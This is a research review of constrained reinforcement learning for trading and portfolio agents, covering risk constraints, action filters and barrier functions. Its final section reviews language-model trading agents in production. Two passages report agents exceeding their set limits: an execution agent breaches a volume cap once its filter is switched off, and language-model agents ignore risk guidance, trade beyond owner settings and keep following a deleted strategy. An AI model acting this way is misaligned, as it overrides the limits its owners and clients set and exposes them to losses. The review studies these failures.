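With the yearly coin, the share of days in breach has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 5 points. By Cantelli's inequality, the probability of reaching 10% is at most 25/(25 + 25) = 50%, which is also the true probability. With the daily coin, the standard deviation is about 1.4 points and the bound is 7%. A constraint on both the mean and the variance would thus favour the daily coin. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), a successor to CPO, is named after this inequality.

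A chance constraint limits how many accounts fall below their floor, but not how far they fall. An account that ends one point below its floor counts the same as one that loses everything. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for the size of losses by averaging the worst share p of outcomes. Suppose a strategy has 20 equally likely yearly outcomes, and the worst two are losses of 30% and 18%. The CVaR for the worst 10% is 24%, so the strategy satisfies a CVaR limit of 25% even though it has a one in 20 chance of losing 30% in a year.

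An algorithm can compute CVaR without sorting the outcomes:

CVaR = min over v of v + E[max(L − v, 0)] / p

where L is the loss and v is now a threshold. In the example the best v is 18, which gives 18 + 0.6/0.1 = 24. The formula turns CVaR into an ordinary expectation with one more number to adjust. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) does this by updating the policy first and then λ and the threshold. Training is still harder than with an average cost. Kim, Cho and colleagues, in *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, point out that risk measures such as CVaR are nonlinear, which makes it difficult to show that an algorithm converges to the best policy. There is also less data to learn from, since only 100 of 10,000 simulated runs fall in the worst 1%.

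The choice of L matters as much as the choice of CVaR. *Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises the reward for the CVaR of each period's loss, which it distinguishes from the CVaR of the total loss at the end. An account could keep its daily CVaR under 2% and still build up a deep drawdown through a long run of small losses.

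Hu and colleagues instead limit the CVaR of the final loss. When that limit binds, their investor cuts exposure after losses but keeps it after gains, and may raise it near the end. This makes sense for a client who cares only about the final value. But keeping or raising exposure after gains could breach a drawdown limit, because an account that goes from 100 to 150 and back to 100 has no final loss but a drawdown of 33%.

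Conditional drawdown at risk applies the CVaR idea to drawdown. Chekhlov, Uryasev and Zabarankin proposed it in *Drawdown Measure in Portfolio Optimization*, which Hsieh cites. It is the average drawdown over a given share of the worst days on a path. Over 260 days, the worst 5% is 13 days. If drawdown is 25% on five of these and 15% on the other eight, the measure is 18.8%. The account passes a 20% limit on this measure despite spending five days well below its floor. The measure equals the maximum drawdown when the share is only the single worst day, and the average drawdown when it includes all days.

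An almost-sure limit must hold with probability 1, so it covers every path the model can produce, except for a set of paths whose total probability is zero. The table compares the five types using the yearly coin toss.

| Constraint | Example of a limit | What it bounds | Does the yearly coin toss pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Breach days average at most 5% | The average over runs | Yes |
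| Chance constraint | At most 5% of runs have over 5% breach days | The share of runs over the limit | No, 50% of runs do |
| CVaR | The worst 5% of runs average at most 5% breach days | The average of the tail | No, they average 10% |
| Conditional drawdown at risk | The deepest 5% of daily drawdowns average at most 20% | The average of the tail | Depends on how deep B's drawdowns are |
| Almost-sure limit | No run has over 5% breach days | Every path in the model | No |

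The last row corresponds to a mandate with a hard limit. The other rows correspond to mandates that allow some breaches, and few clients would accept breaches in half of all accounts.

### Putting the remaining budget in the state

An agent can't enforce an almost-sure limit unless it observes how close it is to the limit. In standard Lagrangian training, the policy doesn't observe the costs already incurred in the run, so the agent can't reduce its risk as they add up. State augmentation adds this information to the agent's observations. For a drawdown limit, the added variable is the ratio W/M, as before. For a limit on the number of breach days, it is the number of breach days still allowed.

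Sauté RL, short for "safety augmented", uses this idea to turn a constrained problem into an ordinary one. It tracks the remaining budget z, which starts at b and falls by the cost of each step:

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − costₜ

The general version divides the result by a discount factor, which Sootla and colleagues set to 1 in their experiments. The agent observes z in addition to its usual inputs. It receives its normal reward while z is zero or more, and −n at every step once z is negative, where n is a large number. Any standard algorithm, including PPO, can then train the agent, because only the simulator changes.

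Suppose a mandate allows 12 breach days a year, about 5% of 252. An agent with policies A and B could follow B until it has used its 12 breach days, which would take about 120 days on average, and then switch to A. It would earn about 7.9% a year, almost as much as with the yearly coin, but no run would have more than 12 breach days. A trained agent could do better by saving its allowance for the days when a breach earns most. This assumes that A never breaches. If prices can push an account over its leverage cap without a trade, the agent has to keep some of the allowance in reserve.

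For a hard drawdown limit, the cost is 1 whenever drawdown exceeds d, and the budget is zero. z becomes negative only at the first breach, so the agent needs W/M in its state to tell beforehand how close it is to the limit. With d = 20%, it can learn that a large position is safe enough at W/M = 1 but likely to end in the −n penalty at W/M = 0.82. It can also take more risk again after a recovery, because W/M rises with the account's value, while z never rises.

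Sootla and colleagues prove that if n is infinite and the best policy for the altered problem has a finite cost, that policy satisfies the limit with probability 1 and is the best of all policies that do. The theorem applies to an exactly optimal policy, and training only approximates one. It also applies only to the simulator's price movements. If the simulator can produce a fall of any size between trades, the only safe exposure is one equal to the cushion, as in the rule by De Franco and colleagues. If it replays past prices, the agent is protected only against falls that occurred in that history.

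In practice n has to be finite. On the double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over budget, but values of 10,000 and above increased it. Sootla and colleagues attribute the increase to numerical problems, since the normal cost of a step in that task was between 0 and 1.

The Sauté paper tests each method with five seeds and 100 runs per trained policy. On a simple pendulum task, no run by a Sauté agent exceeded the budget, with PPO or either of two other algorithms. Agents trained with CPO or a Lagrangian exceeded it in some runs. The paper describes the Sauté policies as safe with probability 1, but 500 runs without a violation are consistent with a true violation rate of up to 0.6%. In a harder navigation task, a few Sauté runs went over budget, while the CPO and Lagrangian agents did so regularly. Agents with a constraint on CVaR failed on a robot-arm task.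 They did better at navigation, though a significant number of runs still went over budget.

On the double pendulum, an agent that couldn't observe z became too cautious, left much of its budget unused and performed worse. Sootla and colleagues also trained one agent on budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100, and it kept to budgets of 40 and 80 in tests. A manager could use this to train a single agent for clients with different loss limits. However, they didn't test several constraints at once, though nearly every mandate has several, and each additional constraint adds a number to the state. Their method also does nothing to prevent violations during training.

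### Portfolios trained under constraints

*Augmented Lagrangian Risk-constrained Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization (Student Abstract)* (Enkhsaikhan and Jo, 2025) is one of the few portfolio studies that report how often a constrained agent breaks its limit. The limit is on value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only in a given share of cases, such as 5% of days. The agent chooses non-negative weights that add up to 1, so it can't borrow or sell short, and it pays a fee of 0.25% on trades.

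A cost network predicts the VaR of each allocation from past data. The violation C is the amount by which predicted VaR exceeds the investor's limit, or zero if it doesn't. The agent then minimises

−Q + λC + (ρ/2)C²

where Q is the expected reward of the allocation. The squared term makes this an "augmented" Lagrangian. It penalises large violations even while λ is still low, which should reduce the swings of the basic method. After each round the algorithm adds ρ times the measured violation to λ, and it gradually increases ρ up to a cap. Because C is never negative, λ can only rise, as with a budget of zero.

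The comparison includes DDPG, an actor-critic method that chooses one definite action in each state, and BPG, a risk-averse policy-gradient method.

| Method | Objective | Average annual return | Violations | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | Expected return | 40.3% | 154 | 0.28 |
| PPO | Sharpe ratio | 26.6% | 187 | 0.22 |
| TRPO, a trust-region method | Sharpe ratio | 26.8% | 93 | 0.39 |
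| BPG | Risk-averse return | 33.0% | 28 | 0.34 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | Return with a VaR limit | 35.7% | 0 | 0.34 |

The constrained agent had no violations, and its annual return was 4.6 percentage points lower than DDPG's. The result is encouraging, but Enkhsaikhan and Jo's two-page abstract omits the VaR limit, the number of days in the test and the number of seeds. A loose limit would be easy to satisfy, and without the number of days, 28 violations could be many or few.

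Losses can exceed the limit even with zero violations. If the 5% VaR is 2%, the portfolio should still lose more than 2% on about one day in 20, and VaR doesn't measure how much more. The study has no drawdown limit, and its agent couldn't have broken a leverage limit.

Enkhsaikhan and Jo removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Performance fell to 96% of the full version's without the multiplier, 94% without the squared term, and 89% without both. They don't define performance, but it is unlikely to be return, since unconstrained DDPG earned more than the full version. The figures also don't show which part prevented the violations.

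Enkhsaikhan and Jo also published a longer article on the method, which Yıldız and colleagues describe as the closest constrained-learning treatment of their own problem. But Yıldız and colleagues didn't train a Lagrangian agent, so their test can't show whether one would have breached their mandate more or less often than their best agent did.

Other work reports returns or general risk instead of breaches. In *Neural-Progressive Hedging* (2022), a portfolio agent had to keep enough cash to meet forecast withdrawals while managing its CVaR. Its average return was 14% or 18% higher than a DDPG agent's, depending on the CVaR level, but those figures don't measure how often it ran short of cash. *MARS* (Chen, Li and Wang, 2026) shifts control between cautious and aggressive agents. Its abstract claims a significantly lower maximum drawdown on major share indexes but gives no drawdown limit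 or breach count.

The files released with *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* contain the agent with the drawdown penalty described earlier, although their prefix, "CPPO", might suggest constrained PPO.

Some designs combine training with other safeguards. Zhang (2025) trains a derivatives-hedging agent to reduce CVaR and adds a safety layer that solves a small optimisation problem before every action, but tests it only on synthetic markets. Judging by its title, a paper by Choudhary, Orra and colleagues (2026), cited in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reliability Based Bi-Objective Portfolio Optimization* (2026), combines a CVaR constraint with "action repair". When a system corrects actions before executing them, a low breach rate may be entirely due to the correction. To find out what the agent learned from the constraint, a developer would have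 to count breaches with the correction switched off.

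## Can breaching actions be ruled out or corrected before an order is sent?

A developer can rule out active breaches of a leverage or concentration limit if the check uses correct prices and positions. The developer can either restrict the agent's actions to permitted portfolios or let it propose any portfolio and correct the proposal before it becomes an order. Neither method stops passive breaches, and for a drawdown limit both depend on an assumption about how far prices can fall.

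### Action spaces without forbidden portfolios

A neural network can output any numbers, so the developer needs a formula that turns them into a permitted portfolio. For an account that may not borrow or sell short, the usual choice is the softmax:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

where sᵢ is the network's score for asset i. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 become weights of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Whatever the scores, the weights are positive and add up to 1. For an agent that may go long or short in one index, f = 3·tanh(s) keeps exposure between −3 and 3, because tanh always lies between −1 and 1.

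A ban on borrowing and short selling also holds between trades, because falling prices can't put an account into debt if it owns everything outright. A leverage cap of 3.0 holds only at the moment of the trade. The same is true of a cap on a single share's weight, because that weight grows when the share outperforms the rest of the portfolio.

A plain softmax can't enforce limits on groups of assets. *Simplex Decomposition for Portfolio Allocation Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (Winkel, Strauß and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an investor who wants at least 30% in green technology and at most 15% in fossil energy. It treats both limits as minimums, because holding at most 15% in fossil energy is the same as holding at least 85% in everything else.

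Their method splits the money into parts and lets the agent allocate each part freely within a group of assets. In their worked example, assets 1 and 3 must together receive at least 30%, and assets 2 and 4 at least 50%. The agent divides 30% of the money between assets 1 and 3, 50% between assets 2 and 4, and the remaining 20% among all five assets. Suppose it first puts 18% in asset 1, 12% in asset 3, and 25% each in assets 2 and 4, then splits the remaining 20% equally between assets 1 and 5. Assets 1 to 5 then receive 28%, 25%, 12%, 25% and 10%, which satisfies both minimums.

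If two overlapping groups have floors of 70% and 60%, at least 30% of the money has to be in assets that belong to both, so the method allocates that part first. Anything else the agent puts into the overlap counts towards both floors and reduces what it still has to set aside for the second group. Winkel and colleagues prove that this construction can produce every portfolio the mandate allows and no others.

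They compared it with three methods that penalise violations during training. Each of their 100 experiments used a different random pair of limits on 12 Nasdaq shares and cash. In a simulator based on prices from 2010 to 2020, their agent returned 32.7% a year on average and the best penalty method 30.5%. On actual prices from 2021 the figures were 55.2% and 52.2%, but the 95% intervals overlap and the test covers only one very good year. For a mandate, it matters more that their agent can't choose a forbidden allocation, while the penalised agents can.

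The construction handles only two group limits, whereas the mandate Yıldız and colleagues tested has five, plus a cap on concentration. Winkel and colleagues expect the decomposition to become more complex as limits are added.

### Exploring inside and outside the limits

Many agents explore by drawing each action from a normal distribution centered on their current choice. This distribution is unbounded, so draws can exceed the intended range. If the average exposure is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.2, about 31% of draws exceed 1 and require borrowing.

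The developer can truncate the policy's distribution of actions at the limits. *Continuous-Time Optimal Investment with Portfolio Constraints* (Chau, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2024) shows that for an investor with logarithmic utility who must keep exposure within an interval, the best exploratory policy is a truncated normal distribution. Before truncation, its mean is the Kelly fraction μ/σ² and its variance is m/σ², where m is the weight the developer puts on exploration.

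Truncation can move the average action well away from the best one. With μ = 6%, σ = 20% and m = 0.01, the distribution before truncation has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the mandate bans short selling and borrowing, exposure must stay between 0 and 1. The truncated distribution then has a mean of 0.75, although the best permitted exposure is 1. Chau and colleagues show that this gap closes as m goes to zero, so an agent can narrow it by exploring less as training goes on.

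Li, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Dynamic mean–variance portfolio selection with no-shorting constraints and unknown investment opportunity sets*, found a way to avoid truncation. The investor in their model wants a given expected final wealth with as little variance as possible and may not sell short. During training, the agent draws its positions from an ordinary normal distribution. Only the average of that distribution must satisfy the ban, so individual draws may be short. They prove that, with a suitably chosen amount of noise, the average of the best such policy is exactly the best portfolio without short positions.

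The noise has to be proportional to the distance between current wealth and a number w, which the algorithm adjusts until expected final wealth is on target. For a given w, the investor tries to end with wealth as close to w as possible. The algorithm compares policies whose positions are also proportional to the distance between current wealth and w. The noise multiplies the expected squared distance between final wealth and w by the same factor for all these policies, so the policy that was best without noise is still best with it.

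If the best permitted holding in a share is zero, the average is also zero, and half of the agent's exploratory trades in that share are short sales. These do no harm in a simulator, but each would be an active breach on a client's account. The agent therefore has to explore in simulation and trade only the average once it goes live.

The proof assumes that prices move without jumps and that the agent trades continuously. *Continuous-Time Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection Reinforcement Learning Problems for a Markov Regime-Switching System* (Zhang, Li and Zhang, 2026) extends the result to markets that switch between conditions such as bull and bear. Both papers deal only with a ban on short selling, so neither shows that the same method works for a leverage cap or a drawdown limit.

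### Scaling, projecting or refusing

The developer has to decide how an action filter changes a portfolio that breaks a limit. Suppose gross leverage is capped at 2 and the agent proposes weights of (2.0, −1.5, 0.5) in three assets, which would bring gross leverage to 4.

Scaling halves every position, which gives (1.0, −0.75, 0.25).

Projection finds the permitted portfolio nearest to the proposal, usually the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. Under a leverage cap, it reduces the size of every position by the same amount and closes any that would reach zero. Here the amount is 0.75 and the result is (1.25, −0.75, 0). The squared changes add up to 1.375, compared with 1.625 for scaling.

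The scaled portfolio halves every position in the agent's proposal and has the same Sharpe ratio before costs. The projected portfolio changes the mix of positions: its long position is 1.67 times its short position, up from 1.33, and it no longer includes the third asset. If the agent held that asset to offset a risk in the other two, projection removes the hedge.

Projection can also breach another limit. In this example it raises concentration H from 0.41 to 0.53, so if the mandate caps H at 0.45, a filter that checks only leverage fixes the leverage breach but causes a concentration breach. The filter has to find a portfolio that satisfies all the limits at once.

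A filter can reject a breaching order, but that works only if the current portfolio is within its limits. For the account whose leverage drifted from 3.0 to 3.86 when prices fell, an order that brings leverage down to 3.4 still leaves it above the cap. Rejecting every such order would prevent the agent from reducing the breach, so the developer needs to make an exception for orders that bring an account already in breach closer to its limits.

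### A volume cap in a simulated market

*Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits* (Borjigin and He, 2025) tests a filter on an order-execution agent that has to sell 100,000 shares over a 390-minute trading day on two simulated exchanges. Each minute, the agent chooses how many shares to offer on each exchange and the lowest price it will take. The agent's trades may make up at most 10% of an exchange's volume in that minute, and it may not sell too far below the best available bid, for example more than 0.5%.

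If the agent proposes to sell 300 shares on an exchange that trades 2,000 a minute, the filter cuts the order to 200. If the order's price is too low, the filter raises it to the lowest permitted price, and the order may then take longer to fill.

Borjigin and He compared this agent with one without a filter over 100 simulated days. They measured cost as how far the average sale price fell below the starting price, in basis points.

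| Strategy | Breaches per day | Largest share of a minute's volume | Average cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with filter | 0 | 9.8% | 2.15 | 1.8 |
| Agent without filter | 1.7 | 15.3% | 2.05 | 2.5 |
| Schedule that follows expected volume | 0 | 10.0% | 2.45 | 1.6 |
| Equal amounts every minute | 0 | 10.0% | 2.80 | 1.1 |

The filter removed all the breaches and raised the trading cost by 0.10 basis points, or $100 on a $10 million order. The increase isn't statistically significant (p is about 0.3). Borjigin and He conclude that compliance cost almost nothing, but their result is also consistent with a true cost of up to roughly 0.3 basis points. The breach counts also call for some caution, because the results list no breaches for a strategy that sells everything at once and takes about 100% of a minute's volume.

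The filter costs more when the cap is tighter. At a cap of 5% of volume, the average cost rose to about 3.5 basis points, while raising the cap from 10% to 50% saved only 0.3 basis points. In a thinner market with half as many traders, the agent with the filter paid about 3.1 basis points and the agent without it paid 3.0. The agent without the filter often traded 15–20% of the volume to finish on time.

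Training had also penalised both agents for proposing forbidden trades, but this wasn't enough to make them comply. When Borjigin and He switched the filter off halfway through a run, the agent that had traded within the cap all morning soon sold about 20% of one minute's volume during a burst of trading. This got it slightly better prices.

A filter can check a volume cap only against an estimate, because nobody knows a minute's volume until the minute is over. Under a 10% cap, a filter that expects 3,000 shares to trade will allow an order for 300. If only 1,500 shares trade, that order makes up 20% of the volume. Borjigin and He didn't test orders too large to complete within the cap. They note that traders sometimes exceed their usual limits to finish such an order, and suggest an override with human approval.

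The paper proposes that the firm prove its compliance with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that would let an auditor confirm that every trade obeyed the rules without seeing the trades. The researchers didn't generate any such proofs, but checked the trading logs in the ordinary way and used a mock verifier in place of the real one.

### A barrier for drawdown

Drawdown depends on later prices, so a drawdown filter can't just compare an order with a fixed cap. It can instead use a control barrier function, which turns the limit into a condition on the next step. *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Orra, Choudhary and Thakur, 2026) uses one in a system called BRaG. Its agent first learns to imitate a blend of five trading strategies and then trains on market returns with PPO. The filter is active in both stages.

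The barrier function is the distance between drawdown and its limit:

B = d − D

The filter forecasts tomorrow's value of B for the proposed trade and requires

B(tomorrow) ≥ (1 − α)·B(today)

With α = 0.1, the setting in BRaG, a day's forecast loss may use up at most a tenth of the remaining distance. B is the cushion divided by the running peak, so the condition amounts to

forecast loss ≤ 0.1 × cushion

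If the filter forecasts a 1% fall in shares, the agent may hold up to ten times its cushion in shares, the same limit the earlier exposure bound gives when the largest possible fall is 10%.

The barrier's 1%, by contrast, is an estimate from recent prices, and losses can exceed it. For each share, Orra and colleagues take the average daily return over the past 20 days and subtract one standard deviation. If returns followed a normal distribution, a share would do worse than this on about one day in six. The filter is more cautious than that sounds, because it adds up the forecasts as if all shares had a bad day together, and because the factor of 0.1 means that the account breaks its floor only if the loss is more than ten times the forecast.

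The filter permits the largest positions after quiet periods, when a sudden fall would do the most damage, because ten times a small forecast can still be small. After a calm month, for example, the forecast might be a fall of 0.4%. Ten times that is 4%, so the filter allows a position of 25 times the cushion, and a fall of just over 4% in one day takes the account through its floor. If a share has risen so steadily that its average return exceeds its standard deviation, the forecast is a gain and the filter doesn't limit that share at all.

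When a trade fails the test, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted trade, measuring distance in numbers of shares. Ignoring fees, the correction to each holding is proportional to the forecast loss in money per share. If two companies have the same forecast percentage loss but one trades at 400 and the other at 40, the filter cuts ten times as many shares of the first, worth a hundred times as much, even though both are equally risky per dollar.

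### BRaG's drawdowns

Orra and colleagues tested BRaG on 30 shares in each of four countries from January 2024 to September 2025, without borrowing. The learning agents' figures are averages over five training runs, with standard deviations for drawdown.

| Market | BRaG, maximum drawdown | PPO, maximum drawdown | Buy and hold, maximum drawdown | BRaG, total return | PPO, total return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
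| United States | 18.0% ± 1.3 | 16.2% ± 1.6 | 15.9% | 54.0% | 35.6% |
| London | 11.4% ± 1.2 | 13.5% ± 1.7 | 17.3% | 64.2% | 32.3% |
| India | 15.2% ± 1.4 | 15.4% ± 2.0 | 15.9% | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Taiwan | 28.4% ± 2.2 | 26.5% ± 3.0 | 33.8% | 106.8% | 66.5% |

Orra and colleagues credit the filter with BRaG's comparatively low drawdowns, but plain PPO, which had no drawdown filter, had smaller drawdowns in the United States and Taiwan, and the difference in India is negligible. London is the only market where BRaG's advantage in drawdown is larger than the variation between runs would easily explain. BRaG did earn much higher returns in every market.

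When Orra and colleagues removed only the filter from the American agent, maximum drawdown rose from 18.0% to 25.9%, while the return hardly changed. The rest of BRaG's training apparently produces an agent that takes more risk than plain PPO, and the filter brings its drawdown down to a level similar to PPO's.

It is harder to say whether BRaG obeyed its drawdown limit, d, because Orra and colleagues list the forecast window and α for these tests but not d. In a separate experiment on the American shares, they varied d from 5% to 20% and found the best Sharpe ratio at intermediate values. If any limit in that range applied in Taiwan, the agent's average maximum drawdown of 28.4% was well above it.

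### What a filter cannot do

A filter acts only on orders, so it can't stop price moves from pushing the account over a limit between trades. The developer can leave room for these moves by giving the filter a tighter cap than the mandate's. For example, the filter has to cap leverage at 2.5 to keep it within 3.0 after a 10% fall in prices. The developer could also let the filter send its own orders when a limit is broken. The filter would then be a second trading program that sells in falling markets, and the developer would need to test it as one.

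A filter that works from wrong prices can approve an active breach. Suppose its records show a position of 190 and equity of 100, and the agent wants to buy another 10 under a leverage cap of 2.0. The filter calculates leverage of 2.0 and approves the order. But the price has fallen by 10% since the last update, so the position is worth 171 and equity is 81. Leverage was already 2.11, and the purchase raises it to 2.23. Unfilled orders cause a similar error. If the filter doesn't count a purchase until it fills, it can approve a second one that would take the combined position over the cap.

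Sometimes there is no permitted action. The account with leverage of 3.86 has to sell 60 to get back to 3.0. If the market trades 200 a day and the account may be at most 10% of the volume, it can sell only 20 a day. It has to either exceed the volume cap today or stay above the leverage cap for about three days. No projection can satisfy both limits, so the mandate or the risk department has to determine which one may be broken.

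BRaG's filter has this problem as soon as an account falls below its floor. B is then negative, and the condition requires a forecast recovery of a tenth of the shortfall by the next day. If every share is forecast to lose value, even an all-cash account fails the test. Orra and colleagues don't say what the filter does in that case. The agent might also fail the test before the account reaches the floor, because the daily limit on how many of each company's shares it may trade could stop it from selling as many as the filter requires.

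### Training with the filter on

An agent trained without a filter learns the consequences of its own actions. If the developer adds a filter afterwards, it changes some of those actions before they reach the market, and the agent's plans may no longer work. Suppose an execution agent has learned to leave 20,000 shares for the last hour, when the market trades 100,000. With a new 10% volume cap, it can sell only 10,000 of them, leaving 10,000 unsold at the end of the day. If the cap had been in force during training, the agent would have been penalized many times for unsold shares and learned to start selling earlier.

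Borjigin and He treat the filter as part of the market during training. The agent proposes a trade, the filter corrects it, and the agent observes the result of the corrected trade. A policy-gradient method such as PPO should still record the proposed action, because that is the one sampled from the policy. If it records the corrected action instead, it calculates the probability of an action that was never sampled, and the update is wrong.

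The agent also needs to observe whatever determines the correction. The state in Borjigin and He's study includes recent trading volume, so the agent can tell roughly how much it will be allowed to sell. BRaG's agent observes its cash, holdings, prices and eight technical indicators for each share, but not the running peak. It therefore can't tell whether the filter will accept a large purchase or cut it to almost nothing.

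When an agent trains behind a filter that scales proposals down to a leverage cap of 2.0, proposals of f = 2, 5 and 50 all lead to the same trade and the same reward, so the reward gives the agent no reason to lower a proposal from 50 to 2. The agent also stops exploring once its proposals are far above the cap, because random variation between 45 and 55 doesn't change what it holds. It may comply with the cap for years and still have learned a policy that would bankrupt the account on the first day without the filter.

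Penalising the difference between the proposed and the corrected action encourages the agent to propose permitted trades. Borjigin and He penalise the size of each proposed violation, and Orra and colleagues add a penalty for trades that fail the barrier condition. Such a penalty makes corrections rarer, but enough profit can outweigh it, as with other penalties in the reward. For example, the agent that sold 20% of a minute's volume had been trained with a penalty.

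A firm that relies on a filter has to plan for the filter's failure. If the software crashes, the safest default is to send no orders, but existing positions stay open and can still lose enough to breach a drawdown limit. A second check that runs on separate software and price data, such as a broker's pre-trade controls, can catch orders that the first one lets through by mistake.

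## Do language-model trading agents keep leverage and loss limits?

Language-model trading agents reliably keep leverage and loss limits only when other software enforces them. Written instructions affect how they trade, but in the published records, agents often ignored risk guidance, used the same leverage in calm and turbulent markets, and in some cases lost more than half their money.

A laboratory trains the language model for general tasks, often partly by reinforcement learning, and a developer then connects it to a trading account. The agent hasn't learned to trade from a reward based on an account's profit. It gets its mandate from written instructions, settings the owner chooses, or limits in the tools that carry out orders.

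*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), a paper from the crypto laboratory DX Research Group, calls everything between the owner's mandate and the finished trade the "operating layer". The software may add a setting in this layer to the model's prompt, where the model can fail to follow it, or enforce the setting through a check on the order that the model can't bypass. Instructions also have no effect between runs, so an agent that runs every four hours can't respond to a loss in between, however well it follows them.

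### Two fleets of agents

In September 2026 the same laboratory published *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), a record of several thousand agents on two systems that the laboratory had built and run.

The first, DX Terminal Pro, used real money. For 21 days in February and March 2026, agents traded 12 memecoins (cryptocurrencies based on jokes) for the owners of 3,505 accounts. Every agent used the same model, Qwen3-235B, and decided about every five minutes whether to buy, sell or wait. Each trade cost 2.3%. The median account returned 0.492 times its deposit, and 16.2% of accounts made a profit. Owners still withdrew 92% of all deposits, so large accounts probably lost much less than small ones or left much of their money idle. The agents bought coins outright and couldn't borrow, so DX Terminal Pro provides no evidence on leverage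 limits.

The second system, DXAP, trades perpetual futures, contracts that follow a price and never expire, on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid. The record runs from 8 June to 15 August 2026 and covers 500 to 599 agents, of which 91 to 117 were active at once. Most traded at live prices in paper accounts, which start with an imaginary $10,000. Six users also traded with real money, in positions of $14 to $2,000. Barton and colleagues analyse all the accounts together, so their results can't be used to tell whether agents took less risk with real money. On one day in July, 86 of the 91 active agents used the same model, qwen3.7-plus, so the results largely reflect how that model trades.

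The laboratory builds the software around the model, so it has an interest in finding that this software matters most. However, much of the record is unflattering. By 26 July the DXAP fleet had lost $217,000 after fees, and in August it made money on 41% of its completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of human traders on the same exchange. Barton and colleagues also list three of their earlier findings that they have retracted.

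### The same leverage in calm and wild markets

Leverage in the DXAP record means a position's size divided by the collateral set aside for it, not the gross leverage of the whole account. A $5,000 position at a leverage of 5.0 requires $1,000 of collateral and adds only 0.5 to the gross leverage of a $10,000 account. If the price moves against the position by nearly 20%, the exchange liquidates (closes) it because the collateral is almost gone, and the account loses about 10%. Most of these agents were probably well within a typical cap on gross leverage, but two such liquidations would use up nearly all of a 20% drawdown limit.

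Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 positions, all closed by 24 July, into six equal groups by price volatility in the 24 hours before each trade.

| Volatility group | Hourly volatility | Median leverage | Median position | Share liquidated | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (calmest) | 0.31% | 5.0 | $3,500 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| 2 | 0.49% | 5.0 | $4,000 | 2.2% | −0.34% |
| 3 | 0.70% | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
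| 4 | 0.94% | 5.0 | $5,140 | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| 5 | 1.22% | 5.0 | $5,405 | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| 6 (wildest) | 1.75% | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

To keep the risk to its collateral constant, an agent that used leverage of 5.0 in the calmest group would have had to use about 0.9 in the most volatile group. The median agent didn't reduce leverage, and positions tended to be larger in more volatile markets. If hourly returns are independent, a 20% price move is about 13 times the typical daily fluctuation in the calmest group but 2.3 times in the most volatile group.

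The exchange or its simulator liquidated 205 of the positions, or 3.2%, and these accounted for 74% of gross loss. Of the 205, 128 belonged to agents that used a momentum strategy (buying what has recently risen) with trade frequency set to its maximum of 5. These agents held about 11% of all positions, so roughly 18% of their positions were liquidated, compared with 1.4% for the rest of the fleet. None of the 411 momentum positions at lower frequency settings were liquidated.

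Barton and colleagues conclude that owners determine the risk when they set up the agent. That is plausible, but the owners chose their own settings, and those who wanted the most frequent trading may also have asked for more risk in other ways. Lowering the trading frequency therefore wouldn't necessarily have prevented the liquidations.

Real accounts would probably have done worse, because the simulator didn't include slippage (the gap between the expected price and the price an order gets) and liquidated positions roughly twice as late as Hyperliquid would. The record doesn't give each account's drawdown, so we can't tell how many agents would have broken a drawdown limit.

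### Instructions compared with enforced settings

The laboratory tried to make agents more careful by requiring them to calculate and state how far the price was from liquidation before opening a position. Agents complied in 45% of the decisions that opened a position, but they chose the same position sizes as when they omitted the statement. Positions opened with the statement were liquidated 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the others.

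Barton and colleagues read the statement as a sign of aggressive intent. The groups compared weren't randomly chosen, so the comparison gives no reason to think that stating the distance causes liquidations. If position sizes were the same, the aggression must also have taken another form, such as choosing more volatile contracts or holding losing positions for longer. The unchanged sizes are better evidence that the instruction failed, since the agents worked out the risk but didn't act on it.

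Agents responded more to an explicit number. When owners named a leverage in their instructions, the rank correlation between that number and the leverage used was 0.836. The risk-tolerance setting raised leverage by 0.425 per level, or 1.7 between its lowest and highest levels. At least for leverage, these results fit poorly with the paper's main claim that the surrounding software determines behaviour more than the owner's text does. But the high rank correlation doesn't show that agents complied, because it would be a perfect 1 even if every agent used twice the leverage its owner named.

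DX Terminal Pro and DXAP both let owners choose five settings and write a strategy in their own words, which could conflict with the settings. In DX Terminal Pro, agents mostly followed the settings. Agents with the lowest activity setting and text that insisted on trading made a trade in 3.95% of their decisions, compared with 1.51% without such text. Barton and colleagues describe this as elevated but bounded, though the rate was 2.6 times as high. In DXAP, agents followed the text and traded far more often than their frequency setting allowed. These conflicts involved only trading frequency, and the record has no test of a leverage cap against instructions to exceed it.

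An agent may keep following old instructions after its owner changes them. DXAP agents keep notes for later decisions, and one opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted. It was still citing the old text three weeks later. A client who tightens a limit would also need the software to clear the agent's notes.

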